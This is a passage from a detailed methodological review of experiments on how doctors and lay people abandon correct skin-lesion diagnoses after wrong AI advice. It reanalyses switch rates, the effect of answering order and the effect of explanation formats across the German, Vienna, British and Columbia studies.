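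The index is also poorly suited to this experiment. No GP corrected a diagnosis after wrong advice, so the hit rate was zero for every GP for whom it could be calculated. With two lesions per GP, the rates can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and *z* is infinite at 0% and 100%. Researchers normally adjust such extreme values before calculating a score, but the paper does not report whether or how this was done.

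A more basic problem is that the score reflects both resistance to wrong advice and diagnostic knowledge. A GP who misdiagnosed both lesions at the start had no correct answer to keep and almost certainly ended up in the non-resilient group. At least four GPs and possibly as many as 20 were in this position (derived). The switch rate avoids this problem by excluding answers that were wrong at the start.

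The resilient GPs reported using a dermatoscope more regularly than the others (p = 0.005 for diagnosis and 0.023 for management). They were also more confident in dermatology, though for diagnosis the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). Age, sex, training and general trust in technology showed only what the paper calls "moderate tendencies". In the paper's preprint, *Do GPs trust Artificial Intelligence insights*, Micocci and colleagues expected both trust and expertise to influence how far GPs followed the AI, but the results support expertise more than trust.

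That support is weak, because one or two people can change the result of a comparison between five GPs and 45. The researchers tested several characteristics and report no adjustment for multiple testing, which makes a chance finding more likely. Regular dermatoscope users may also have initially diagnosed more lesions correctly, giving them more chances to count as resilient. The researchers would have to compare switch rates between users and non-users to separate these explanations, but they do not report this comparison.

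Micocci and colleagues nevertheless conclude that AI tools are better suited to senior or specialist clinicians than to less expert ones. This advice gives more weight to the harm from wrong answers than to the benefit from right ones. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (Krakowski, Kim and colleagues, 2024) pooled ten studies of clinicians working with and without AI. With AI, the share of cancers caught rose more among non-dermatologists (from 66.3% to 79.3%) than among dermatologists (from 81.8% to 86.5%). Giving AI only to specialists would protect GPs from its errors but would also withhold it from the doctors it helps most.

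The British survey shows the same trade-off. Correct advice raised GPs' diagnostic accuracy by 16.5 points on eight lesions, and wrong advice lowered it by 24 points on the other two. On these figures, an AI would do more harm than good if it were wrong on more than about 41% of lesions (calculated as 16.5 / (16.5 + 24)), compared with about 60% in Vienna. This calculation treats a missed melanoma and an unnecessary referral as equally bad, so the acceptable error rate for real patients would depend heavily on which errors the AI made.

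### How far the results can be trusted

The study's main weakness is that it had only two altered lesions. The 50 GPs gave 100 answers about them, but if the melanoma happened to look unusually harmless, every GP faced the same misleading picture. Adding participants would not solve this. The paper recommends more cases and equal numbers of each type in future studies.

The researchers also excluded 23 of the 73 GPs who took part, almost a third, because they did not finish the survey or complete it correctly. The paper does not compare them with the 50 who remained. If less confident GPs were more likely to give up, the final sample is more confident than GPs in general, and the true switch rate could be higher.

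The participants knew that the survey was a simulation with no real AI, and no patient could be harmed by a mistake. This could have affected the results in either direction. Some GPs may have seen no reason to defer to an imaginary program. Others may have accepted its diagnosis as part of the exercise, like the invented patient details, and changed their answers more readily than in a real consultation.

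The three Skin Analytics employees among the nine authors declared non-financial competing interests. The paper names a public funding round in which Innovate UK listed a proposed grant of £750,100 to the company, partly to bring its skin cancer detection service into the National Health Service. The company therefore had a stake in how GPs would receive such a tool. According to the paper, the company's employees contributed resources, while other authors analysed the data and wrote the text. A finding that GPs abandon half their correct diagnoses when an AI is wrong is also unlikely to help the company sell its service, so the small number of lesions is a stronger reason to doubt the switch rate than the commercial link.

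## The German dermatologist experiment of 2025

The third planted-error experiment is the largest, and the only one with published counts for all eight combinations of right or wrong first answer, advice and final answer. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 223 dermatologists online between June and September 2023. They mainly wanted to know whether psychological traits, such as a general readiness to trust technology, affect how appropriately doctors rely on AI. They had to include wrong advice because, if the AI were always right, they couldn't tell whether doctors who followed it did so wisely or blindly.

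Most participants responded to a single email sent to every member of the Professional Association of German Dermatologists. They received no payment. Of the 256 people who took part, the researchers kept the 223 who passed the attention checks. These dermatologists had an average of 15.5 years of experience in the field, ranging from none to 50.

The article describes the material only as "24 sets of lesion images" and does not specify whether they were dermoscopic images or ordinary photographs. The researchers adapted the task from Vodrahalli and colleagues, who took their lesion images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration database. Berger and colleagues report that this earlier study also used 24 lesions, so the German group may have reused its images as well as its procedure.

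### The slider and its middle band

Participants rated each lesion on a slider from 0 ("definitely benign") to 100 ("definitely malign"). The AI's verdict then appeared on a scale next to their own answer, and they could move their slider before going on. The AI was simulated. The researchers picked five of the 24 lesions at random and gave each the wrong verdict, so the advice was right for the other 19 (79%). They told participants at the start that the AI was 80% accurate, but didn't reveal which verdicts were wrong until the end.

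A "benign" verdict appeared at a random point between 15 and 25 on the scale, and a "malignant" verdict between 75 and 85, with the exact position varying between participants. The AI's apparent confidence was therefore always fairly high but never complete, and it gave no clue to whether the verdict was right. A real classifier's confidence can be more helpful. The classifier that Vodrahalli and colleagues trained for their dermatologists gave probabilities that closely matched how often it was right, so a low-confidence verdict was a useful warning.

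An answer counted as correct if it fell between 61 and 100 for a malignant lesion or between 1 and 40 for a benign one. Answers from 41 to 60 counted as wrong for every lesion. Küper and colleagues chose this rule because people in earlier research had tended to use the middle of such a scale when they were unsure. Berger and colleagues used a similar slider for spotting deepfakes and randomly assigned only the answers at the exact midpoint to one side or the other.

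Because of the middle band, a dermatologist can lose a correct answer without adopting the AI's. Suppose a dermatologist rates a benign lesion at 35, sees the AI wrongly put it at 80, and moves to 45. The dermatologist still thinks the lesion is more likely to be benign, but the final answer counts as wrong. In the results this is pattern 100, the same as a move to 80. The switch rate therefore includes both shifts into uncertainty and changes of diagnosis, and the article does not report how many of each there were. For a malignant lesion the two would probably have different consequences, since a dermatologist who moves from 70 to 50 may well still take a biopsy.

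The band can also make correct answers easier to lose than to gain. Suppose a dermatologist rates a lesion at 30 and the AI rates it at 80. Moving 11 points towards the AI would lose the correct answer if the lesion is benign, but it would take a move of 31 points to correct the error if the lesion is malignant. A dermatologist who always moved 20 points would therefore lose the correct answer on the benign lesion without gaining one on the malignant lesion.

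The scoring has the opposite effect on first answers inside the band. A dermatologist's first answer of 55 on a malignant lesion already counts as wrong, and a nudge to 61 counts as a correction. Which effect is larger depends on where the first answers were.

### How often the dermatologists changed their answers

The table arranges the eight patterns by first answer and advice. The totals and most of the percentages are derived from the published counts.

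| First answer | AI advice | Final answer right | Final answer wrong | Total | Share that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 2,847 | 6 | 2,853 | 0.2% |
| **right** | **wrong** | **487** | **82** | **569** | **14.4%** |
| wrong | right | 139 | 1,245 | 1,384 | 10.0% |
| wrong | wrong | 3 | 543 | 546 | 0.5% |
| All cases | | 3,476 | 1,876 | 5,352 | |

In the 1,115 cases with wrong advice, the dermatologists were right at first in 569 and then switched to a wrong answer in 82 of these, a switch rate of 14.4% (95% confidence interval about 12% to 17%, derived by treating the answers as independent). When the AI agreed with them, they abandoned only 6 of 2,853 correct answers, so second thoughts can explain almost none of the switching. Since there were 82 switches among 223 dermatologists, at least 141 of them never abandoned a correct answer after wrong advice (derived).

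The dermatologists mostly kept their own answers whether the AI was right or wrong, so the 14.4% switch rate alone doesn't show that they were good at spotting the AI's errors. Of the 1,384 cases in which their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they corrected only 139, a relative AI reliance of 10.04%. Across both kinds of disagreement, they switched to the AI's answer in 221 of 1,953 cases, or 11% (derived). The Vienna raters switched to the classifier's top diagnosis in about 52% of disagreements, but those were all between two different named diagnoses, while the German count includes cases in which the dermatologist was undecided.

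In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people deferred to correct advice more often than to wrong advice. In the German experiment, the rate was four percentage points higher for wrong advice, but the scoring alone could have produced that gap, so it is not strong evidence of a real difference.

Overall accuracy rose by about one percentage point, from 63.9% to 64.9% (derived). It rose by 3 points where the advice was right and fell by 7 where it was wrong, but right advice was almost four times as common. The largest individual gain was four lesions and the largest loss was two. Dermatologists who copied the AI would have scored 79%. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate, but nobody had told them their own accuracy. The strict scoring also makes their unaided performance look worse than a simple benign-or-malignant choice would.

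### Weight of advice

Küper and colleagues also used the slider to calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a participant moved toward the AI's verdict as a share of the initial distance from it. A negative value means the participant moved away from the advice. They capped values at −1 and 1 because a few extreme ones could distort the average. For example, someone who starts at 78, sees advice at 80 and moves to 90 would otherwise have a weight of 6.

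The dermatologists gave correct advice slightly more weight than wrong advice, and the difference was statistically significant (t = 4.2, p < 0.001). The article rounds both averages to 0.1, which hides the gap between them. The test result corresponds to a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of the difference was about 0.1, as the published figures suggest, the averages were only about 0.03 apart. The 0.28 and 0.03 are derived from the article's figures.

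The article's printed effect sizes do not help interpret the results. It gives a Cohen's d (a difference expressed in standard deviations) of 4.5 for the one-point rise in accuracy, which would be enormous. The test result implies a d of about 0.22 (derived). The 4.5 matches the standard deviation of the change in accuracy, so it was probably printed as d by mistake.

Küper and colleagues conclude from the weights that dermatologists could to some extent tell right advice from wrong. The average weights are weak evidence for this, because they include lesions on which the dermatologist and the AI agreed. They agreed more often when the advice was right, since the dermatologists were usually right themselves. A dermatologist who moves from 70 to 80 after seeing advice at 83 has a weight of 0.77, even though the diagnosis stays the same. People who could not recognise bad advice, but grew surer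 whenever the AI agreed with them, might produce the same result. Comparing only the lesions on which they disagreed would be a better test, and others could run it because the data are public.

### Trust and confidence

After the task, participants rated their trust in the AI on a five-point scale. Those who trusted it more corrected more of their errors after right advice but gave up more correct answers after wrong advice. With each extra point of trust, relative AI reliance was about 5 percentage points higher and relative self-reliance about 7 points lower (derived from the regression coefficients). These results fit the explanation of Tschandl and colleagues, who had proposed that trust brings both the benefit and the harm but had not measured trust.

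Trust explains little of the variation in how much dermatologists relied on the AI or on themselves. The article reports that it explains 24.1% of the variation in relative AI reliance and 21% in relative self-reliance, but the accompanying test statistics imply only about 6% and 4% (derived). The published percentages appear to be correlations of 0.24 and 0.21 that should have been squared. It is also unclear whether trust affected reliance or the reverse, because participants rated their trust after using the AI, and having just followed its advice may have led some to report more trust.

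Dermatologists who generally trust technology also trusted this AI more, which led them to rely on it more, whether its advice was right or wrong. Enjoying technology, feeling in control of it and enjoying demanding mental work (the "need for cognition") had no significant effect.

The researchers inferred confidence from the slider and counted a first answer as confident if it was within 20 points of either end. Confident dermatologists were more often right, gave the advice less weight and kept more of their correct answers. They were not significantly less likely to accept correct advice after a wrong first answer, so Küper and colleagues do not regard confidence as harmful in itself. The researchers had also expected confidence to change the relationship between trust and reliance, but it did not.

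The link between confidence and keeping correct answers partly results from the scoring. A dermatologist who rates a benign lesion at 5 has to change the rating by 36 points before the correct answer counts as lost, while one who starts at 38 has to change it by only 3. If both moved the same distance towards the AI's answer, the more confident one would still keep more correct answers.

### Two findings on experience

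Küper and colleagues compared the 62 dermatologists who had up to five years of experience with the 161 who had more. Accuracy rose from 63.51% to 64.25% in the less experienced group and from 64.10% to 65.22% in the more experienced group. These gains did not differ significantly. Yet the researchers report that experience reduced reliance on the AI, partly because more experienced dermatologists trusted it less.

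The second finding comes from a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the relationship between two variables runs through a third. For each additional year of experience, the effect through trust was −0.001 on the weight of advice, −0.001 on relative AI reliance and +0.001 on relative self-reliance. From these values, we calculate that 20 more years of experience would, through trust, lower relative AI reliance by about 2 percentage points and raise relative self-reliance by about the same amount. These figures are rough because the published values have so few digits.

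The findings are compatible because a dermatologist who follows the AI less often misses some good advice but also avoids some bad advice. In this experiment, the average dermatologist had about 6.2 chances to correct an error after right advice and 2.6 chances to lose a correct answer after wrong advice. If both rates fell by 2 percentage points, the dermatologist would correct about 0.12 fewer errors and lose about 0.05 fewer correct answers. That is a net loss of 0.07 correct answers, or 0.3 percentage points of accuracy. The comparison of the two experience groups had a margin of error of about 1.3 points, too large to detect an effect that small (all figures in this paragraph are derived).

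Experienced doctors relied more on their own judgment. Küper and colleagues write that this contradicts the Vienna study, but both results can hold, because wrong advice can mislead experts less often than beginners and still mislead them. The finding agrees better with Vodrahalli and colleagues, who found that more experienced dermatologists were less likely to change their answers after advice. Although the experienced dermatologists in the German sample were more self-reliant, years of experience did not correlate significantly with accuracy.

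### Weaknesses in the analysis and the setting

The researchers had planned to test the psychological factors together in a structural equation model, which estimates all the relationships between a set of variables at once. The model met two of their criteria for fit to the data but failed two others, including a measure of error on which it scored 0.15 against a limit of 0.08. They dropped it and analysed the factors separately, and they disclose this departure from their preregistered plan. Separate analyses cannot show whether experience still matters once a general readiness to trust technology is taken into account. Running many of them also increases the risk of a chance finding. The counts in the eight-pattern table do not depend on the model, so its poor fit does not affect the switch rate.

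Recruitment may also have biased the sample. Dermatologists who answer an unpaid survey about AI may be more interested in the subject than their colleagues, or more sceptical and keen to say so. The article gives no response rate for the recruitment email, so the size of any bias is unknown.

The participants also received no patient history and no explanation from the AI. In an earlier study by Küper and Krämer, laypeople assigning artworks to periods followed the AI more than the dermatologists did. Küper and colleagues suggest that the higher risk of medical decisions may have made the dermatologists cautious. But a wrong answer in this survey put no patient at risk, so the difference may owe more to the dermatologists' professional habits or confidence in their own expertise.

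Each dermatologist saw wrong advice on only five lesions. Their first answers were right in 51% of those cases and 67% of the others (derived), so the lesions with wrong advice were evidently harder, even though they were chosen at random. A gap that wide would be very unlikely if each participant had a different random five, which suggests that everyone saw wrong advice on the same images. The 14.4% would then be based on many dermatologists but only five lesions, a milder form of the problem in the British survey.

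The article also does not separate wrong advice on malignant lesions from wrong advice on benign ones. The 82 lost answers may include cancers that dermatologists came to think were harmless, moles they came to think were cancers, and lesions of either kind they were no longer sure about.

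## Studies in which the classifier's own errors misled dermatologists

Two studies gave dermatologists a classifier's real output, without planted errors. Both classifiers are now old, so their accuracy is only of historical interest, but the dermatologists' reactions to the classifiers' mistakes are a useful comparison for the three experiments that planted errors.

### Melanoma or nevus, with a real classifier

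Maron and colleagues ran their survey in the summer of 2019 with twelve board-certified dermatologists from nine German university hospitals. Each dermatologist had a set of 100 dermoscopic images, half melanomas and half nevi, and no image appeared in more than one set. In the first part of the survey, the dermatologists called each lesion benign or malignant and rated their confidence. In the second part, they saw the same images with their earlier answer, the classifier's diagnosis and the classifier's confidence as a percentage.

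The classifier consisted of 24 networks of the same design. For each batch of 50 test images, the researchers trained a separate network on images outside that batch, so no network gave advice on an image it had been trained on.

The table gives averages across the twelve dermatologists.

| First answer | AI advice | Share of cases | Changed their answer | Classifier's confidence | Dermatologists' confidence before and after |
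|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 55% | 0% | 74.5% | 67.9% → 80.3% |
| **right** | **wrong** | **10%** | **39%** | **32.9%** | **63.2% → 47.9%** |
| wrong | right | 27% | 46% | 65.4% | 60.8% → 46.0% |
| wrong | wrong | 8% | 1% | 35.8% | 62.3% → 69.8% |

The 39% switch rate is based on only about ten of each dermatologist's roughly 94 usable cases. The average dermatologist abandoned the correct answer in about four of those ten, and one more switch would have raised that dermatologist's rate by about ten points. Across the study, dermatologists abandoned about 47 correct answers in roughly 120 cases (derived).

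The 95% confidence interval runs from 23.2% to 55.6%. If the 120 cases were independent, it would be about 30% to 48% (derived), but each dermatologist contributed ten of them. The width of the published interval implies that individual switch rates had a standard deviation of about 25 points, while chance alone would produce about 15 with ten cases each (both derived). Some of these dermatologists were therefore probably much easier to mislead than others, and a different twelve could have given a noticeably different average.

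Even the lower end of the interval is above the 14.4% switch rate in the German planted-error experiment. The averaging method doesn't explain the gap. When Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed the German data by averaging each dermatologist's own rate, as Maron and colleagues did, the result corresponded to a switch rate of 14.9% (derived).

### Whether the dermatologists knew when to trust it

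The dermatologists accepted correct advice in 46% of the cases they had first got wrong (interval 33.1% to 58.4%). Maron and colleagues conclude that accuracy improved partly because dermatologists could judge when to trust the classifier. The difference between 46% and 39% is weak evidence for this, because the two intervals overlap almost completely.

Most of the improvement would have happened even if dermatologists had been unable to tell right advice from wrong. When a dermatologist and the classifier disagreed, the classifier was right about two and a half times as often as the dermatologist. Dermatologists adopted the classifier's answer in 43% of all disagreements. If they had done so equally often whether it was right or wrong, their accuracy would have risen by about 7.3 percentage points (derived), compared with the actual rise of 8.6.

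The classifier's confidence gave the dermatologists a clue to when it was wrong. It averaged 32.9% when the classifier wrongly contradicted a correct answer and 65.4% when it rightly contradicted a wrong one. The dermatologists made some use of this, since confidence averaged 63.3% in the disagreements where they changed their answer and 53.7% where they did not. But ignoring low-confidence contradictions would probably have preserved many of the correct answers they gave up.

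Wrong advice also affected the dermatologists' confidence, which the switch rate does not measure. When the classifier contradicted a correct diagnosis, confidence fell by about 15 points on average, counting both dermatologists who switched and those who didn't. When the dermatologist and the classifier were both wrong, confidence rose by 7.5 points. These dermatologists had not abandoned a correct diagnosis, but they may be less likely to order the biopsy that would reveal the mistake.

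The direction of a switch also matters to patients. Of all the changed answers, 72% went from benign to malignant, which suggests that these dermatologists, like the British GPs, accepted a malignant classification more readily than a benign one. But that figure combines good and bad switches. Based on the published results, anywhere from none to all of the bad switches could have been melanomas that a dermatologist switched from malignant to benign (derived), so the study can't show how much of the 39% was dangerous.

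The dermatologists showed no clear improvement in resisting bad advice with practice. They learnt their results after the first of two AI-supported surveys, and in the second they accepted correct advice more often (52%, up from 39%). In both surveys, they averaged about two wrong switches in five opportunities each (derived from rounded counts). With numbers this small, a real change in either direction could easily have been missed.

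All twelve participants were co-authors of the paper, answered under their own names, and knew that half the lesions were melanomas. Maron and colleagues chose a small group to ensure conscientious work, and they acknowledge that it included no trainees. Co-authors of a study of AI support may be more open to AI advice than other dermatologists, which could partly explain the high switch rate.

Dermatologists almost never changed an answer that matched the classifier's, so Maron and colleagues doubt that second thoughts explain the changes to other answers. But a doctor whose answer matches the classifier's has less reason to reconsider. A group that looked at the images twice without advice would have shown how often dermatologists change their answers on a second look alone.

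### To biopsy or not

Vodrahalli and colleagues mainly studied laypeople but added an experiment with 37 practising dermatologists, most of them in the United States. Each dermatologist saw a series of lesions, one image per lesion, and used a slider to indicate whether they would biopsy each one. They then saw advice and could move the slider.

The advice came from a ResNet-18, a smaller version of the network used in Vienna, that the researchers had trained to separate malignant from benign lesions. It was right on 83.3% of the images. Some dermatologists saw its output labeled as coming from an AI, and others saw the same kind of output labeled as coming from people. The second label was false, but the errors were the network's own.

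| Label on the advice | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Moved the slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.6% | 74.0% | 29.7% |
| Human | 67.9% | 74.2% | 29.8% |

The label made almost no difference to these averages. But the study had so few dermatologists that the label could still have had a sizeable effect on whether they moved the slider. Vodrahalli and colleagues also point out that in practice doctors usually get human advice from a colleague they know and trust, whereas these dermatologists received it from strangers.

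The last column gives activation rates, not switch rates. Vodrahalli and colleagues call a participant "activated" if the slider moves by at least 3.5% of its length, the width of its knob. A dermatologist who moves from 70 to 80 after the advice agrees with them counts as activated, and so does one who moves from 30 to 40 without changing the decision. Dermatologists left their answer nearly unchanged about 70% of the time, but the 29.7% activation rate combines right and wrong advice, so it doesn't show how often bad advice reversed a good decision.

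The finding that experienced dermatologists changed their answers less often has the same limitation, because it also concerns slider movements. It doesn't show whether they ignored mainly bad advice or good advice as well. When dermatologists did move the slider, experience had no significant effect on how far they moved it.

### Why the biopsy study gives no clear switch rate

Berger and colleagues included the AI-labelled half of this experiment in their reanalysis of ten datasets. In that half, 20 dermatologists each judged 24 lesions, for a total of 480 decisions. The network was right on 83% of the lesions, which works out to four errors. Berger and colleagues chart the reaction to wrong advice for each dataset, but their text gives only the pooled rates for all ten.

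Their other results allow an estimate of how many cases a switch rate for the dermatologists would be based on. The dermatologists' first answers disagreed with the network in 35% of cases, or about 168 decisions. The network was right in 400 of the 480 decisions and the dermatologists in about 324, a difference of 76. Exactly one side is right in each disagreement when there are only two choices, so the network was right in about 122 of the 168 and the dermatologists in about 46 (all derived).

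The gain in accuracy doesn't show how many of those 46 correct answers the dermatologists gave up. They had about 31 more correct answers after the advice than before. If they gave up none of the 46, they corrected 31 of their 122 errors, or 25%. If they gave up half, they corrected 54, or 44% (all derived). Neither is implausible. The pooled rates from all ten datasets would produce a gain of about 32 correct answers, which fits well, but many other combinations of rates would too.

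Other researchers could calculate the rate directly, because the individual answers are public. AIMS's *HAIID*, a data page from a Stanford lab, lists the judgments before and after advice, along with the network's recorded output. The result would still be based on about 46 decisions on four lesions.

### What natural errors offer and what they cost

A classifier's own errors occur on lesions whose appearance misled it. In a two-way task, wrong advice can only be the other answer, so how persuasive it is depends on the image. A nevus that a network mistakes for a melanoma may well have irregular colours or borders, and a doctor who looks again after the advice may find something that appears to support it. Natural errors also come with the classifier's real confidence, and doctors can treat low confidence as a warning.

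The errors also occur at the classifier's real rate, so researchers can weigh harm against benefit. In the melanoma study, dermatologists corrected about three wrong answers for every correct one they abandoned (derived). *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a similar balance for a newer kind of AI, a language-model assistant called CORA. In it, 46 physicians in dermatology answered questions, rather than diagnosing images, and then saw CORA's answer and sources. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones.

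These totals don't give a switch rate, however. The physicians first answered correctly 521 times and abandoned about 4% of those answers (derived), but CORA may well have agreed with most of the 521. To calculate one, a study of natural errors has to report separately how often the AI contradicted a correct answer.

Researchers who use a classifier's own errors can't choose how hard the affected cases are. Counting only cases that dermatologists first answered correctly helps, and in the melanoma study they don't seem to have been especially unsure of the correct answers that the classifier then contradicted. Their initial confidence averaged 63.2% for those answers and 67.9% for correct answers that the classifier then confirmed, a small difference with wide margins of error.

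Hard cases also make final accuracy a poor guide to the harm done by wrong advice. Liu gives the example of an experiment in which 258 laypeople planned trips with AI advice. The share of their answers that were correct fell only from 47.3% before wrong advice to 45.7% after it. Liu therefore argues that researchers must measure people's starting accuracy on the cases where the AI is wrong.

Cases in which the classifier is wrong and the dermatologist is right become even scarcer as classifiers improve. Maron and colleagues collected theirs from some 1,130 readings, with a classifier that was wrong 18% of the time. With one that was wrong 5% of the time, they would have needed about 4,300 readings to collect as many, assuming dermatologists were still right on 56% of its errors (derived).

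## An experiment on whether the AI or the human answers first

A classifier's natural errors are scarce, but researchers can select images so that every participant sees some of them. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in two online experiments, reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They also varied whether participants saw the AI's suggestion before or after forming their own view. Tschandl, who led the Vienna experiment, is a co-author.

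The preprint dates from December 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. The statistics below come from the preprint. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the published version by the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, gives the same rounded figures for the largest gain and loss among lay people.

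### The two tasks

| | Lay people | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 623 | 153 |
| Task | Melanoma or nevus | Up to three diagnoses, typed in |
| Main conditions | Melanoma, nevus | Atopic dermatitis (eczema), pityriasis rosea (a temporary rash), Lyme disease, cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (a cancer of immune cells in the skin) |
| Images per person | 12 | 12 |
| Images with wrong advice | Exactly 2 (17%) | 2.5 on average (21%) |
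| Accuracy without AI | 69.7% | 11.5% (first diagnosis listed) |

Another 320 medical students did the same task as the physicians. Everyone worked from clinical images without a patient history, and half the images showed dark skin.

All the wrong diagnoses were errors the classifiers had actually made, but the selection of images inflated the AI's accuracy only in the physicians' task. The lay people's classifier had a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across categories) of 85%, so two errors in 12 images roughly matched its real performance. The physicians' classifier had a balanced accuracy of only 47.8% on the four main diseases, but the researchers chose mostly images it had got right, so the AI advice the physicians saw was right about 79% of the time.

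Participants saw the advice in one of four forms:

- the AI's prediction and its confidence, with no explanation
- a heat map of the image areas that contributed most to the prediction
- similar images that carried the predicted diagnosis
- a short written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images

The classifier, not GPT-4V, made the diagnosis. The researchers gave GPT-4V the classifier's answer, right or wrong, and instructed it to list visible reasons for that answer and nothing else. When the classifier was wrong, the error had arisen naturally, but GPT-4V argued for it on the researchers' instructions.

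The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one form of advice and one answering order. In the human-first order, participants diagnosed the image alone and then saw the advice, as in the planted-error experiments. In the AI-first order, they saw the image and the advice together and gave a diagnosis. They then reconsidered it without the advice, so both groups made the same number of decisions.

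AI-first participants never gave a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so they have no switch rate. Comparing the two orders therefore requires the accuracy of final answers on the images with wrong advice.

### Whether seeing the AI first made wrong advice more harmful

Xu and colleagues write in their abstract that showing the AI first "led to worse outcomes when the AI was incorrect for both groups". But they don't report accuracy for each order on the images where the AI was wrong, either in the text or in the tables. They report final accuracy across all images, which hardly differed between the two orders. With the AI first, it was 0.5 percentage points lower for lay people (95% confidence interval from 2.6 lower to 1.7 higher) and 2.0 points higher for physicians (5.0 lower to 9.1 higher).

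These averages could hide a substantial effect, because the advice was wrong on only one in six of the images shown to lay people. If the AI-first order reduced accuracy by 15 points on those images and made no difference on the others, overall accuracy would fall by only 2.5 points (derived), which is within the interval.

The nearest available evidence is the share of participants who were "deferential", Xu and colleagues' term for people whose final answers were correct only when the AI was correct. These participants misjudged every image that came with wrong advice. The table shows how much larger this share was when the AI answered first, after adjustment for age, gender and other characteristics. The preprint subtracts the AI-first share from the human-first share, so its signs are the opposite of those here.

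| Form of advice | Lay people, difference in points (95% interval) | Physicians, difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +9.7 (−1.7 to 21.0) | −0.2 (−17.3 to 16.8) |
| Heat map | +9.9 (−1.3 to 21.0) | +9.9 (−5.2 to 25.1) |
| Similar images | +9.8 (−0.7 to 20.3) | +9.0 (−12.5 to 30.5) |
| Written explanation | +7.4 (−3.2 to 17.9) | +12.1 (−4.4 to 28.6) |

One limit in the first row is calculated from the published variance because the printed value does not fit the rest of the result and probably has a misplaced digit.

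None of the eight differences is statistically significant by itself, but the four for lay people are very similar. They average about 9 points, with an interval of roughly 4 to 15 (derived, treating the four groups as independent). Seeing the AI first therefore probably made lay people more likely to get both wrong-advice lesions wrong. If the order affected only the additional people who got both wrong, accuracy on those lesions would fall by 4.5 to 9 points (derived), because each of them would lose one or two correct answers out of two.

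The same calculation for physicians gives an average of about 8 points and an interval from −1 to 17 (derived), so the evidence is weaker. Among physicians who saw written explanations, the difference was 19 points before adjustment, and the adjusted interval runs from −4.4 to 28.6. Columbia DBMI quotes Xu as saying that such explanations "produced particularly strong deference" when physicians saw them first, but because the adjusted interval includes zero, this effect is possible but not established.

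Like the resilience index in the British survey, the label also reflects diagnostic knowledge, so it is a poor measure of deference among the physicians. A physician who ignored the advice and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of getting two wrong-advice cases wrong, compared with 9% for a lay person who was right 69.7% of the time (both probabilities derived). If most physicians would have counted as deferential anyway, the order of answering could not have changed the result much.

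When the advice was removed in the second round, accuracy in the AI-first groups changed by 0.2 points for lay people and 2.3 points for physicians, and neither change was significant. This fits anchoring on the AI's answer, but participants had also seen that answer moments earlier and received no new information, so they had no particular reason to change their minds.

The evidence for letting clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's is too uncertain to call clear, especially for physicians, although Xu and colleagues describe their findings as "clear evidence." Still, the human-first order did not detectably reduce final accuracy, so it is a reasonable precaution even if its benefit is small. Zewe describes a similar proposal, to make users give their own hypothesis first, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article on the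 published study. The researchers have promised to share the individual answers, which should let others calculate accuracy on images with wrong advice for each order.

### Whether explanations reduced the harm

An explanation could help people notice that an AI is wrong, for example if a heat map highlights a patch of healthy skin. It could also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. The Vienna researchers couldn't test either effect with their altered advice, because they showed it only as percentages.

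Among lay people, every form of explanation went with a larger loss on wrong-advice images than the prediction alone.

| Form of advice | Change in accuracy, right advice | Change in accuracy, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| **Written explanation** | **+13.4 points** | **−21.1 points** |

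The preprint gives no switch rates. If lay people's initial accuracy was also 69.7% on the images with wrong advice, they abandoned at least 21% of their correct answers when shown the prediction alone and at least 30% when shown the written explanation (both figures are derived). If those images were harder than average, as images that a classifier gets wrong often are, the rates would be higher.

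The extra harm from written explanations is less certain than it looks in the table. After adjustment, the loss on wrong-advice images was 6.2 points larger with a written explanation than with the prediction alone, but the 95% interval runs from 1.3 points smaller to 13.7 points larger (p = 0.108).

Xu and colleagues do report in the main text that written explanations reduced performance significantly more when the AI was wrong (4.8 points, p = 0.035). That figure is hard to reconcile with their other results. It equals the difference in gain with *right* advice (13.4 minus 8.6), so it may not concern wrong advice. In another of their models, written explanations widened the gap between right and wrong advice by 11.3 points (interval 1.0 to 21.6), but nearly half of that comes from the larger gain when the AI was right. The firmest conclusion is that written explanations made lay people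 follow the AI more, with no sign that they helped anyone catch its errors.

Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. Among highly rated explanations of wrong diagnoses, the written ones reduced lay people's accuracy by 12.0 points more than the heat maps did (interval 1.0 to 23.1). This was the only significant result among four such comparisons, so it could be due to chance. But a well-written explanation of a wrong diagnosis may well be more dangerous than a poor one.

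In one example, the classifier labelled an unusual but benign mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V's written explanation supported the label by pointing out that one half of the mole did not match the other. Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign of melanoma. The lay participants had just completed a tutorial on the ABCDE rule, a checklist of such signs, and the researchers had told GPT-4V to follow the same rule. The explanation used criteria that participants had just learnt, which may have made it especially persuasive.

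When the AI was wrong, written explanations also weakened the link between lay people's confidence and their accuracy. Zewe reports that people who saw the explanations were more confident in their wrong answers.

Written explanations gave lay people the largest overall gain because the advice was right on ten of every 12 images, so these results don't show that lay people would be better off without explanations. Based on the figures in the table, the prediction alone would be better only if the AI were wrong on more than about 42% of images (derived), and at that error rate either form of advice would do more harm than good.

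### The physicians' apparent resilience

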